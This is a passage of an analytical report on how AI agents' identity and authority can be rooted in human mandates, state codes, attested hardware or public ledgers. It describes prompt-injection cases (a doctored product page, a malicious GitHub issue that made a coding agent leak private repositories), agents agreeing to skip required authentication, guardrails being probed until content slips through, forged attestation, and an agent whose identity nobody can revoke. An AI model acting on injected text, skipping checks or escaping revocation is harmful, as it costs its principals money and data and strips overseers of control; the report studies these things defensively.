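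The list of triggers does not include Weber herself, which is odd in a design that relies on her signature. She could presumably delete the credential from her account with the supplier, but with forty suppliers she would have to do that forty times or ask an administrator.

The action records serve the same purpose as the receipts in *The Human Root of Trust*. The authenticator writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request, and each record includes a hash of the one before. It also puts the latest hash into every signed request, so the suppliers hold independent evidence of the sequence. An administrator can switch the authenticator off, but doing so leaves a visible gap in the records.

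Nobody has yet built a full version of this. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports no measurements and analyses the design's security only informally. Ganesan estimates that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. One of the three is the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into their software packages. Under the design, a human would have had to approve each publication. It is plausible that this would have blocked the worm, but it assumes that developers asked to approve a release would notice that they hadn't started one.

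The doctored product page would still work against Weber's agent. An order for overpriced pipette tips at €1,900 is within the mandate and below the threshold for new approval. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can misuse any service the mandate permits. But the attacker gains less, because the agent can't sign for another site or spend more than €3,000 on an order without Weber's consent.

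The underlying idea of delegation comes from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South and colleagues. According to Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's summary, the paper extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so that a human could give an agent limited authority that services can verify. The newer design keeps that model and adds keys bound to hardware, attestation, and the runtime's control over which site a signature is for.

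### When the company is the real principal

The supplier expects the company to pay, but Weber's signature proves only that she agreed, not that she may spend the company's money. Only the company can confirm that she is its purchasing manager and may approve orders of this size. A chain that begins with Weber therefore also needs a grant of authority from her employer. Eichholtzer of the World Bank found that existing infrastructure is weak at providing this kind of evidence.

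The law also often holds the organisation responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable, so the customer did not need to find out which employee had approved the chatbot.

A purely personal root would also be awkward when staff change. If Weber resigns, every mandate she has signed should lapse, and a colleague must review and sign replacements before the agents can continue. That review is useful, but a company facing a week without supplies may be tempted to leave her account open. *The Human Root of Trust* rules out companies as principals, which seems a mistake for business use. Blycha and colleagues anchor each agent to a "legal person", a term that includes companies. The Agent Authenticator is a compromise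 in practice, because a human signs the limits while the company's identity service sets policy and can revoke.

### Estonia's agent codes

The state is an obvious alternative for a private customer with no employer to vouch for her, and Estonia has gone furthest in proposing this. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed his AI advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent acting for a person, company or organisation would receive limited powers, such as viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a set amount.

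The plan responds to something people already do. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident, a foreigner with access to Estonia's digital services, who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax office and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally has to enter codes in his login app. The tax office can't tell him from the program, so the program has all his rights there.

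Estonia already has a good system for delegation between people. *Built for Delegation* (Luukas Ilves, 2026), a personal account by the government's former chief information officer, explains that every resident has an eleven-digit code that identifies them and need not be kept secret. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own code, and a stored mandate links her code to the company's and states what she may do and until when. The tax and customs office alone offers more than 191 separate permissions. Software can't have such a mandate because it has no code to put in the record.

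In the design Ilves describes, a person would request a second code from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register. The code would belong to the person's machine identity rather than to any one agent, so she could change software as often as she liked. To stop only one of several agents, she would have to revoke that agent's mandate, because cancelling the code would cut off all of them.

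The plan has since shrunk. In September Anni Lehari, who leads Aruait, a state project on AI agents in public services, said that agents would not receive personal identification codes. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that she called the June announcement a communications tactic. By late October, the draft law offered a voluntary "agent code" only to private individuals, with one agent each, so the instrument maker could not register its purchasing agent. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Odd Inge Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November. It needs a vote in parliament to become law.

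The cabinet approved the bill without settling how an agent would prove that it holds a code. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, told ERR News that the technical solution was not yet known. She said the law would go unused and do no harm if giving agents their own means of authentication and signing proved too complicated or expensive.

Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, thinks this is the wrong order. In an interview, ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, he says that a register alone achieves nothing. If the same ID card opens both a person's full account and a restricted one for her agent, the agent can use the card to log in to the full account, and Ansper expects that sooner or later it will. Each account therefore needs its own means of authentication, as strong as today's ID card. Someone with a hundred agents on separate tasks would need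 the equivalent of a hundred cards. He adds that with some technologies, including those behind the planned European digital identity wallet, a central register may be unnecessary.

That objection is persuasive, and the government's stated aims make it more pressing. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the government wants to distinguish a person's actions from her agent's and ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. A code with strong authentication could distinguish the agent's actions and link them to a person, but safety and control depend on the limits that services enforce. Mõtsküla makes a similar point when he compares a useful identifier to a dog's collar, which gives the dog no status but shows who answers for it. He accepts the government's aim of limited,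 revocable authority but objects to calling it an identity.

The planned database would let services check which agent acts for whom, but privacy is also unresolved here. In the opinion piece *kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, public administration specialist Dauri Kivipuur complains that nobody has assessed the database's effect on data protection. Estonians already accept one code across banks, pharmacies and schools, so another code linked to it may trouble them less than it would people in countries without such a system.

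### Withdrawing authority in law as well as in software

Cancelling a credential doesn't necessarily end the principal's liability. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which a third party may reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. Revocation ends actual authority at once, but a third party who has had no notice of it can still hold the principal to a deal. In *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case, a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained bound to a trader who didn't know about his condition.

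If Weber withdraws the purchasing agent's authority at 2 p.m. and the supplier learns of this at 2.10, the company may owe for everything the agent ordered in between, which could be the €216,000 calculated earlier.

Blycha and colleagues propose to make the legal and technical acts of revocation happen together. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each agent has an entry in a registry and operates under contracts that software can also read and apply. Revoking the agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The principal's system sends the revocation to checkpoints run by the principal and its counterparties, which block any further action under the revoked authority. A supplier that misses the message stops relying on the credential when it expires. The system records when authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped,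 so a court can see how long the gap lasted.

The contract between the company and the supplier can also provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice, and can allocate any loss from the interval. This is the most useful part of the proposal, and two companies could agree to it today without the rest of the architecture. It wouldn't bind a distributor that hadn't signed such a contract, and the effect of a registry entry on outsiders would depend on legislation. The contract may also require a notice period before revocation takes effect, which protects a supplier that has started packing but lets a faulty agent operate for longer. Where a complete stop would be too costly, the proposal suggests narrowing the agent's powers. The detailed message formats haven't been published yet, and the open questions include a formal threat model and empirical testing.

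### Responsible on paper

Ats Albre, president of Estonia's IT industry association, wants the law to ensure that people remain responsible for their agents. He told ERR News that if a robot vacuum cleaner spreads a dog's mess around the house, the owner can't blame the robot or the dog. The comparison works for people who chose their agent, knew the risk and could have prevented the harm.

Weber may have had no such chance. If the agent places 120 orders within her mandate while she is in a ten-minute meeting, the records will correctly trace every one to her. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that agents act faster and in greater volume than the legally responsible person can supervise. They answer that this person exercises judgement in advance, when drafting or approving the rules that the checkpoints will apply.

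This is reasonable if she understood the rules, could have refused to sign, and can withdraw. But her IT department might have written the mandate and asked her to sign it by Friday, and an administrator might be the only one able to revoke it. Her signature would look the same in the records in either case. A fairer record would also name whoever set the limits and whoever could stop the agent, so that an investigator wouldn't look only at the person who signed.

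Weber also doesn't control the model. Ansper points out in his ERR interview that agents get their intelligence from large language models controlled by others, mostly American and Chinese companies. Weber may have to answer for a model that the vendor installed after she signed.

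## Attested hardware as the root: what the evidence proves about an agent

Anna Weber's signature shows what she approved, and her company's certificate shows which program the company meant to run. But the supplier can't tell from either one what is running when an order arrives. Someone may have copied the agent's key to another computer, or an administrator at the cloud provider may have altered the agent's software. Supporters of a hardware root want the supplier to rely on a chip that protects the key and signs a description of the software that is running.

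### The case for a hardware root

If a secure chip holds the purchasing agent's private key, a thief who copies every file on the server still can't sign as the agent. When the company revokes that key, it cuts off one machine rather than an unknown number of copies.

The chip's evidence also comes from below the software that the operator controls. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Similarly, Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter and still produce a correctly signed activity log, because the software whose integrity is in doubt also writes the log.

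Hardware evidence gives the company another way to withdraw authority. If version 7 of the purchasing agent turns out to be faulty, the company can remove version 7 from its list of accepted software. No machine running that version will then get a new key, even one the company has forgotten about.

### How a machine reports what it is running

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and keeps a record of how the computer started. In a measured boot, each piece of start-up software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. The TPM folds each hash into a register:

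*r*ₙₑᵥᵥ = H(*r*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ H(*c*))

Here *c* is the next component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. If an attacker changes a component, the final value no longer matches the expected one. The sequence has to begin with firmware that nothing else has measured.

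Unlike a TPM, a trusted execution environment (TEE) stops the operating system from reading the agent's memory, by isolating a program from the rest of the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures its software at launch. The design is meant to keep out even the cloud provider's software.

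Each vendor has its own format for this evidence. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's Agent Authenticator translates the formats into four assurance levels, so a supplier can write one rule that covers them all. Level 0 keeps the keys in ordinary software, level 1 in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, and level 2 in dedicated secure hardware such as a TPM. Level 3 requires a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the measurement must include the software that launched the agent. A software registry could accept packages only from agents at level 2 or above.

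### One attestation, step by step

The IETF's architecture for Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) has three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. *RATS Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2023) explains that the verifier typically also uses endorsements, such as a vendor's statements about its hardware, and reference values, which are the measurements the verifier expects to see.

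Suppose the purchasing agent runs in a protected virtual machine at a cloud provider, and the company's key service releases the agent's signing key only after the machine passes a check. The virtual machine is the attester and the key service is the relying party.

1. The verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce *n*, a fresh random number that rules out replayed evidence.
2. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and gives the hardware a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key *pk*.
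3. The hardware adds *m*, its measurement of the software, and signs everything with its attestation key *ak*, giving *σ* = Sign(*ak*, *m* ‖ H(*n* ‖ *pk*)).
4. The verifier checks *σ*, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the processor vendor's root key.
5. The verifier compares *m* with the reference values for software the company has approved. It also checks that the processor's firmware is up to date.
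6. If everything matches, the verifier signs a short-lived result. The key service then encrypts the agent's signing key to *pk*, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

The vendor's key is the root of trust for step 4, but the company still writes the list used in step 5. Hardware can't determine which software should get a key. A supplier that wants independent assurance also needs a verifier the company doesn't control.

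In this version, the signing key exists in the key service before it reaches the virtual machine, so the company has to protect both the service and the machine. The virtual machine could instead generate the signing key itself and send the company the public half to certify.

Sokolov tested what happens when parts of such a check fail, using a simulated TPM. One register contained a stand-in for the model's hash, and the signed evidence included a hash of the agent's recorded outcome. The verifier accepted a good machine with a fresh nonce. When Sokolov changed the model's hash, the signature still passed but the comparison failed. The verifier also rejected old evidence sent in reply to a new nonce, and a forged outcome attached to genuine evidence. These results confirm that the protocol's logic works, but a simulated chip can't show how well real hardware resists attack, and the experiment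 didn't measure an actual model.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The evidence behind an "attested agent" usually covers only part of the agent, though a supplier may read the term as covering all of it. In the table, weights are a model's learned numbers, and the system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model.

| Property | Evidence that can support it | What can still go wrong |
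|---|---|---|
| Key location | A secure chip's signed statement that it holds the key and won't export it | Malicious software on the machine gets the chip to sign |
| Platform state | Boot measurements that match the reference values | An attacker exploits a flaw after start-up |
| Agent code | A measurement of the program inside a TEE | The code has a bug or loads an unmeasured plug-in |
| Model weights | A hash of the weights, measured as the machine loads them | The agent calls a model on somebody else's server |
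| System prompt | A hash of the prompt in the same signed evidence | The model doesn't follow the prompt |
| Behaviour | None of the above; checks on the agent's actions give partial evidence | The checks permit a harmful action |

When an agent calls a model over the internet, as many do, an attested program can prove that it contacted the vendor's address, but not which model weights produced the answer. For models that run locally, Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, a design by Bodea and colleagues that extends the protected environment from the main processor to the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

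Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest measuring a fixed set of tools at launch, so that a supplier could confirm that an agent has those tools and no others. They warn that individually harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read files and send email, for example, can leak a customer list.

A matching measurement is useful only if somebody knows what the measured program does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, says that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the approved firmware is running but cannot audit it.

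### Why an unmodified agent can still do the wrong thing

An agent's action depends only on its complete software, including its model and system prompt, and on everything it reads while working. Attestation can give the supplier good evidence about the software, but when the agent is browsing product pages, a stranger may have written part of what it reads.

For a simple program, knowing *f* is nearly enough to predict its behaviour. If the program reorders pipette tips whenever stock falls below 50 boxes, an engineer can read the code and work out what it will do in every case that matters. Kurtz and Krawiecka accept that attesting such a fully specified program effectively attests its behaviour. They argue that this fails for AI agents because, when the hardware takes its measurement, nobody can specify what the agent will go on to do. Randomness isn't the main reason, since a doctored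 product page would still mislead a model that was set up to always give the same answer to the same input.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan lists a 2025 case in which a malicious issue, a public comment of the kind used for bug reports, caused a coding agent to read private repositories on GitHub and publish their contents. Because the attack needed only the text of the issue, hardware measurements of the agent's software would have been the same before, during and after the leak.

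An agent can also be persuaded to skip the security check. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, although their policy required it. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore run the attestation check and stop if the check fails.

### Proving that a safety check ran

One response is to attest the agent's guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe requests or answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but secretly leaves it out. Users can't inspect the developer's server, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's private instructions.

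The design puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent. For each request *x* and response *r*, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with *d* = H(*x*, *r*). A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and check the hash of the exchange. If both match, the user knows that the response came through this guardrail, without having seen the agent's instructions.

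Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing the evidence took about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month), against $0.0104 (about $7.50 a month) for an ordinary one that could run the agent. A company could easily justify the extra cost for a purchasing agent, but a hobbyist might not.

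On a set of chatbot conversations, the guardrail Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A valid proof could therefore accompany an unsafe answer that the guardrail had missed. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test against it until something gets through. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

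Their experiment has a similar gap because both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside services. The enclave could prove that its program called them, but not which weights they used. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the enclave correctly.

The method seems better suited to simple rules than to classifiers. The instrument maker could attest a short program that rejects any item priced more than 20% above its price on an agreed list. The supplier could read the whole program, and the program would reject the tripled price of pipette tips on the doctored page whether or not the agent believed it.

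### Attesting actions as well as software

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with AEGIS, a system that collects evidence about what agents do on shared scientific computing clusters. Each authorised job has a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. A monitor in each machine's operating system records the agent's actions and signs a report every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the job, cut it off from shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

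The researchers tried four attacks. They hid instructions in shared data, left them in a temporary folder used by another person's job, put them in a compromised tool, and had two agents cooperate to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. The comparison systems caught at most two of the four. AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 legitimate actions in six workflows.

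These samples are small. Even if the 12 attack trials were independent, a system that catches only 78% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. The trials were repeated runs of four known attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent trials would be. Similarly, a system with a false-alarm rate of nearly 7% per action would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 42 actions.

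Half a second is also long enough to leak a private key. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically escaped before detection, and many private keys are only 32 bytes long. AEGIS limits the damage from a hijacked agent, but a checkpoint that approves each action before it happens could prevent some of that damage.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't treat harmful actions as violations if an agent's profile is permissive enough to allow them, and they want people to review profiles for high-risk work. In the purchasing example, AEGIS could catch the agent sending files to an unknown address, but an overpriced order to the approved supplier would look normal. In one controlled test, AEGIS detected four attacks with an optional list of known malicious phrases switched on and three with it off. An attacker can try to avoid such a list by rewording a message.

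The system also assumes that the operating system's core, the monitor and the cluster's scheduler are trustworthy. An attacker who controls the core could feed the monitor a false record. Measured boot could support part of that assumption by showing that the machine started with approved software, so the two kinds of attestation are more useful together.

### When the attestation key leaves the chip

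Hardware attestation depends on nobody being able to extract the processor's attestation key. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could do so. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for similar work. The researchers extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's "UpToDate" trust status. In The Hacker News (2025), they say this worked "in some cases". Even partial success matters because one stolen key can sign many false reports.

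An attacker with such a key can produce evidence for any software. The verifier will find a genuine vendor certificate and the expected measurement, even though the agent is running unprotected. On AMD's newest servers, the researchers also extracted a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. An agent's own key might be stored in such a machine, so the attack also undermines the promise that nobody can copy that key.

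Chuang and colleagues also used their forged processor evidence to present an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without any TEE protection. A customer who had paid for a private, attested model could be talking to a different model while the operator read every prompt.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of SEV-SNP and announces no plans for a fix. In a notice about two earlier physical attacks, Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

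Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers did document that physical attacks are out of scope, so a customer who rents from a careful cloud provider has little reason to feel misled. Schneier's objection is strongest when a seller says attestation removes the need to trust the operator, because the operator has physical access to the server.

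The attack also exposes a weakness in assurance levels. A TDX server in a stranger's garage could qualify for level 3, while a company laptop with a TPM gets level 2. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan leaves physical attacks on secure hardware out of scope, so a supplier can't use the level to determine who has physical access to the machine.

### Evidence of a guarded data centre

If the attacker has to handle the server, evidence that it is in a guarded building should help. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines two roots of trust to provide this evidence. The processor maker vouches for the TEE, and the cloud provider vouches for a TPM in the same machine. The protocol links the two sources' measurements so that an operator can't present TEE evidence from one computer and TPM evidence from another. An attacker who extracts an Intel key at home still lacks a TPM certificate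 from the provider. The researchers implemented the scheme on Intel servers rented from Google Cloud, but AMD's current processors lack some of the measurements it needs.

Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a simpler method in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an individual Internet-Draft. It uses a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the processor's identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation. The signer can be the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager, so a relying party still has to decide whose signature to accept.

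Withdrawing an outdated statement is a weak point here. The draft notes that, without a built-in revocation channel, the expiry date is the only standing limit on its use. It recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. If a provider sold a server after two years, the buyer might be able to present the provider's endorsement for another three. The *Physical integrity* essay says a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless, so providers should reset machines before selling them.

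The essay also compares what the large cloud companies offered when it was written. Microsoft Azure signed evidence that a protected virtual machine was in its cloud. Amazon signed the same kind of evidence for Nitro Enclaves, though the essay doesn't count Nitro as a hardware TEE because Nitro doesn't encrypt memory in the same way. Google had no equivalent signature for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines but was reportedly working on one.

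A guarded building makes an attack by an outsider much less likely. It offers less protection against a bribed technician or a government that secretly orders the provider to cooperate. Rezabek and colleagues reason that a cloud provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers. That is plausible for an agent that handles the instrument maker's orders, but less so for one that handles state secrets.

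Location also doesn't protect against flaws that an operator can exploit through software. Fabricked, an attack described in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. Makers can often fix software flaws with updates, so verifiers should reject old firmware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail with an update on current processors.

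### What a high-risk agent would need

Kurtz and Krawiecka would reserve hardware attestation for agents that handle sensitive data, work across organisations, or use models whose origin nobody can otherwise verify. They put it late in a company's plans, after the company has registered its agents and given each one an owner. This order makes sense because proving that an agent is unmodified has little value if nobody knows who should switch it off.

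Suppose the instrument maker wants an agent to install new control software on machines in customers' laboratories, where a mistake could ruin months of work or injure someone. A customer would need fresh evidence that covers the code, model weights, system prompt and tools, checked by a verifier that the instrument maker doesn't run. The evidence should come from a processor on a current list of machines in guarded premises, and the customer should be able to remove a single processor from that list. A simple checkpoint outside the model should also approve each installation.

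The customer would still need evidence of how the agent behaves, which has to come from testing. Independent testers should attack exactly the configuration that the hardware will measure, with full knowledge of its defences and freedom to change their methods. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. The claim would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried.

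Attestation would make those test results more useful. The testers could publish the measurement of the configuration they examined, and customers could refuse any agent whose measurement didn't match. If the company later changed the model or the prompt, the measurement would change and the approval would lapse until someone repeated the tests. An agent that calls a model on a vendor's server could qualify only if the vendor attested that server too.

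## Public ledgers as the root: identities no single authority issues

An employer, a state, a chip maker or a cloud provider can refuse to vouch for an agent, or later stop vouching for it. Supporters of public ledgers want agents to have identities that don't depend on any of them. A public ledger, usually a blockchain, is a record that many independent computers maintain together, so no single operator can quietly change or delete an entry.

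### The case for having no issuer

Suppose the supplier ships Anna Weber's pipette tips through a distributor in another country. The distributor, the supplier and the instrument maker may not agree on a single body to certify agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that issuing identities centrally requires a registrar everyone trusts and a single, lasting endpoint for each identity. Agents lack both when operators copy and retire them within seconds on platforms that distrust each other.

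*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), objects more broadly that outside authorities decide whom most identifiers refer to and when to revoke them. It adds that an identifier may stop working if the organisation behind it fails. If an online marketplace had issued the purchasing agent's identity, it could delete the agent and two years of delivery records because the instrument maker had started buying from a rival. It could also erase the history of an agent whose failures had embarrassed the marketplace. A record that the marketplace can't delete would help investigators and future customers, though a false entry would be equally permanent.

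### From a new key to a third party's check

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string such as did:example:123, whose middle part names the method for looking it up. The company generates a key pair for the purchasing agent, creates a DID and publishes a DID document listing the public keys that others can use to authenticate the agent. Many methods store the document on a ledger, but the standard doesn't require one. With the did:key method, software computes the DID and its document from the public key.

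Anyone can do this, so a DID alone proves to the distributor only that it is dealing with the holder of a particular key. The company therefore also issues a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the DID that the agent can present to others. This credential contains the spending limit and end date Weber approved.

The distributor sends the agent a random challenge, and the agent signs it and returns the signature with the credential. The distributor looks up the agent's DID document to check the signature and the company's DID document to check the credential. It then checks the credential's dates and limits, and whether the company has revoked it, for instance on a published status list. The two companies need no prior technical arrangement.

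The distributor still has to decide whether to trust what the instrument maker says. The ledger supplies the right key for the company's DID but doesn't show that the DID belongs to a solvent company. For that, the distributor might want a credential from a bank or a national company register, and it would then be relying on an authority again.

### A registry for agents

ERC-8004 applies these ideas to agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts. According to Singh's developer guide, *ERC-8004* (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it. ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry issues each agent a token that links to a file with the agent's name, description and contact points. Clients post scores in the reputation registry, and independent checkers post their findings about an agent's work in the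 validation registry.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes an agent's identity on the ledger as a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". It also acknowledges that fake clients can inflate an agent's reputation, and that it can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

The token's owner can sell it, and the agent's reviews go with it. A fraudster could buy an agent with an excellent record and put different software behind it. A supplier that relies on the reviews should at least check when the token was last transferred.

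### Binding an agent to its operator and code

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that aims to prove that the program behind an identifier is the one its owner registered, and that the owner is operating it. BAID uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program turned certain inputs into a certain output.

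A user first obtains a credential from an approved institution that has checked who she is, and uses it to register without publishing her name. She then registers her agent under an identifier that combines a fingerprint of its code, a hash of its configuration, her user ID and a readable name. When the agent deals with a supplier, it builds a chain of proofs about three things:

- **The operator.** A camera captures the user's face, and software turns the image into a vector of 128 numbers. The proof shows that its similarity to a stored template meets a threshold, cos(*v*₁, *v*₂) ≥ *τ*, without revealing either vector.
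- **The configuration.** The agent proves that the hash of its local configuration file matches the one on the ledger.
- **The execution.** For each turn of work, the agent proves that the registered code processed its inputs correctly, and that any answer from an outside model came from the named server. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step.

Generating the proofs on an Apple M1 computer took 15 seconds for the face, 31 for the configuration and 38 to 40 for each of three turns, about 2 minutes 43 seconds in total. Checking a proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds. Registering an agent used about 508,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and deregistering one used about 124,000. If a unit of gas cost a billionth of an ether and an ether cost $2,000, registering an agent would cost about $1 and deregistering one about 25 cents.

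These results show that a supplier could check such proofs with little computation, but an agent would need faster hardware or more time to produce them. Lin and colleagues argue in theory that the system is secure, but they didn't attack the prototype or measure how soon suppliers would refuse a deregistered agent.

The face check doesn't prove that a camera has just captured one of the vectors, so an attacker who controls the computer and has the stored template could submit it twice and get a perfect match. Like hardware attestation, the execution proof can't identify a remote model's weights or rule out that a doctored product page misled the agent.

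### Who can withdraw the identifier

In BAID, the user's account on the ledger owns the agent's entry and can mark it as deregistered, but a ledger doesn't have to give the user this power. Sporny and colleagues define a DID's controller as whoever can change its document, and they allow the controller to be autonomous software. If only the purchasing agent holds the controlling key, a marketplace can't arbitrarily deactivate the DID, but neither can Weber or her company.

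The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let only the agent's own address change its identity entry. The later text gives control to the token's owner, who can be someone else. QuickNode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, explains that the owner typically uses a securely stored key or a wallet that needs several people's signatures. The running agent signs with a separate key, which the owner can clear from the registry. But the owner doesn't have to be a person. Contract code on Etherscan, a site for inspecting Ethereum, lets a sponsor pay to register an agent that then owns its own token.

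Any method that gives people back the power to revoke an agent's identity also brings back an authority. That authority is the company if it keeps the controlling key, or whoever is allowed to write to the revocation registry if suppliers consult one. A quorum spreads the power, for example by requiring any three of five keyholders to agree. No single keyholder can then cut off the agent, but if three lose their keys, the remaining two cannot do so either.

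For most agents, the sensible compromise is to let an identifiable party end the agent's authority but let nobody delete its history. BAID's deregistration does this by changing the agent's status and keeping the earlier records. This compromise gives up the goal of an identity that no authority can withdraw, but it keeps the lasting record that makes ledgers useful to investigators.

### An agent whose identity nobody can revoke

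*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) goes much further in the other direction by deriving an agent's weights from its private key. Suzuki registered the agent, a neural network with 416 weights, on the public test network of Solana, another blockchain. The weights are *W* = HKDF(*sk*), where *sk* is the private key and HKDF is a standard method for expanding a short secret into a longer string of random-looking data.

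At registration, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the agent's public key and a hash of its weights come from the same secret. For every later step, the agent must submit a signature and a proof that it used those weights and continued from its last recorded state. The ledger rejected a test step with substituted weights. In the longest run of the core system, the agent operated for 2.36 days with no rejected steps, resuming twice after interruptions on its host computer. The agent had no useful skill because its weights were random, and ordinary training would break their link to the key.

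On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs that enforce these rules. The programs include no way to pause the agent or replace a stolen key. Anyone who copies the key gains the agent's full authority, and the only remedy is to start again with a new key that has no link to the agent's history. Suzuki suggests that a committee could vote to pause an agent, but hasn't built this.

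When a company revokes an ordinary certificate, suppliers stop accepting the agent, but it may keep running. Suzuki's operator, by contrast, can stop the agent but cannot end its identity. The agent halts if the operator turns off the computer that generates its proofs or stops paying its transaction fees. In an extended version, every step also needs a signature from a second key, which the operator held in the experiments. This version therefore has a human-held control, since withholding that signature would stop even a thief who had copied only the agent's key.

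The agent's private key was also stored in plain text on the host, so the agent held its identity only in a loose sense. Suzuki cites an earlier agent, tee_hee_he, that kept its account keys in trusted hardware and locked out even its developers for the length of a run. If an agent had both that kind of storage and unchangeable ledger rules, people could only shut down the hardware, if they could find it and had access, or persuade services to refuse the agent.

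### Revoking a credential, and starting again with a new identifier

A service can refuse an agent even if nobody can deactivate its identifier. The instrument maker signed the credential that lets the purchasing agent spend the maker's money, so it can revoke that credential without the agent's cooperation. The agent's DID will still resolve and its signatures will still verify, but the distributor will have no evidence that anyone will pay. A credential from another issuer, such as an insurer, stays valid until that issuer revokes it. Deactivating the DID affects everything attached to it, which is useful after a key theft, but only the controller can do it.

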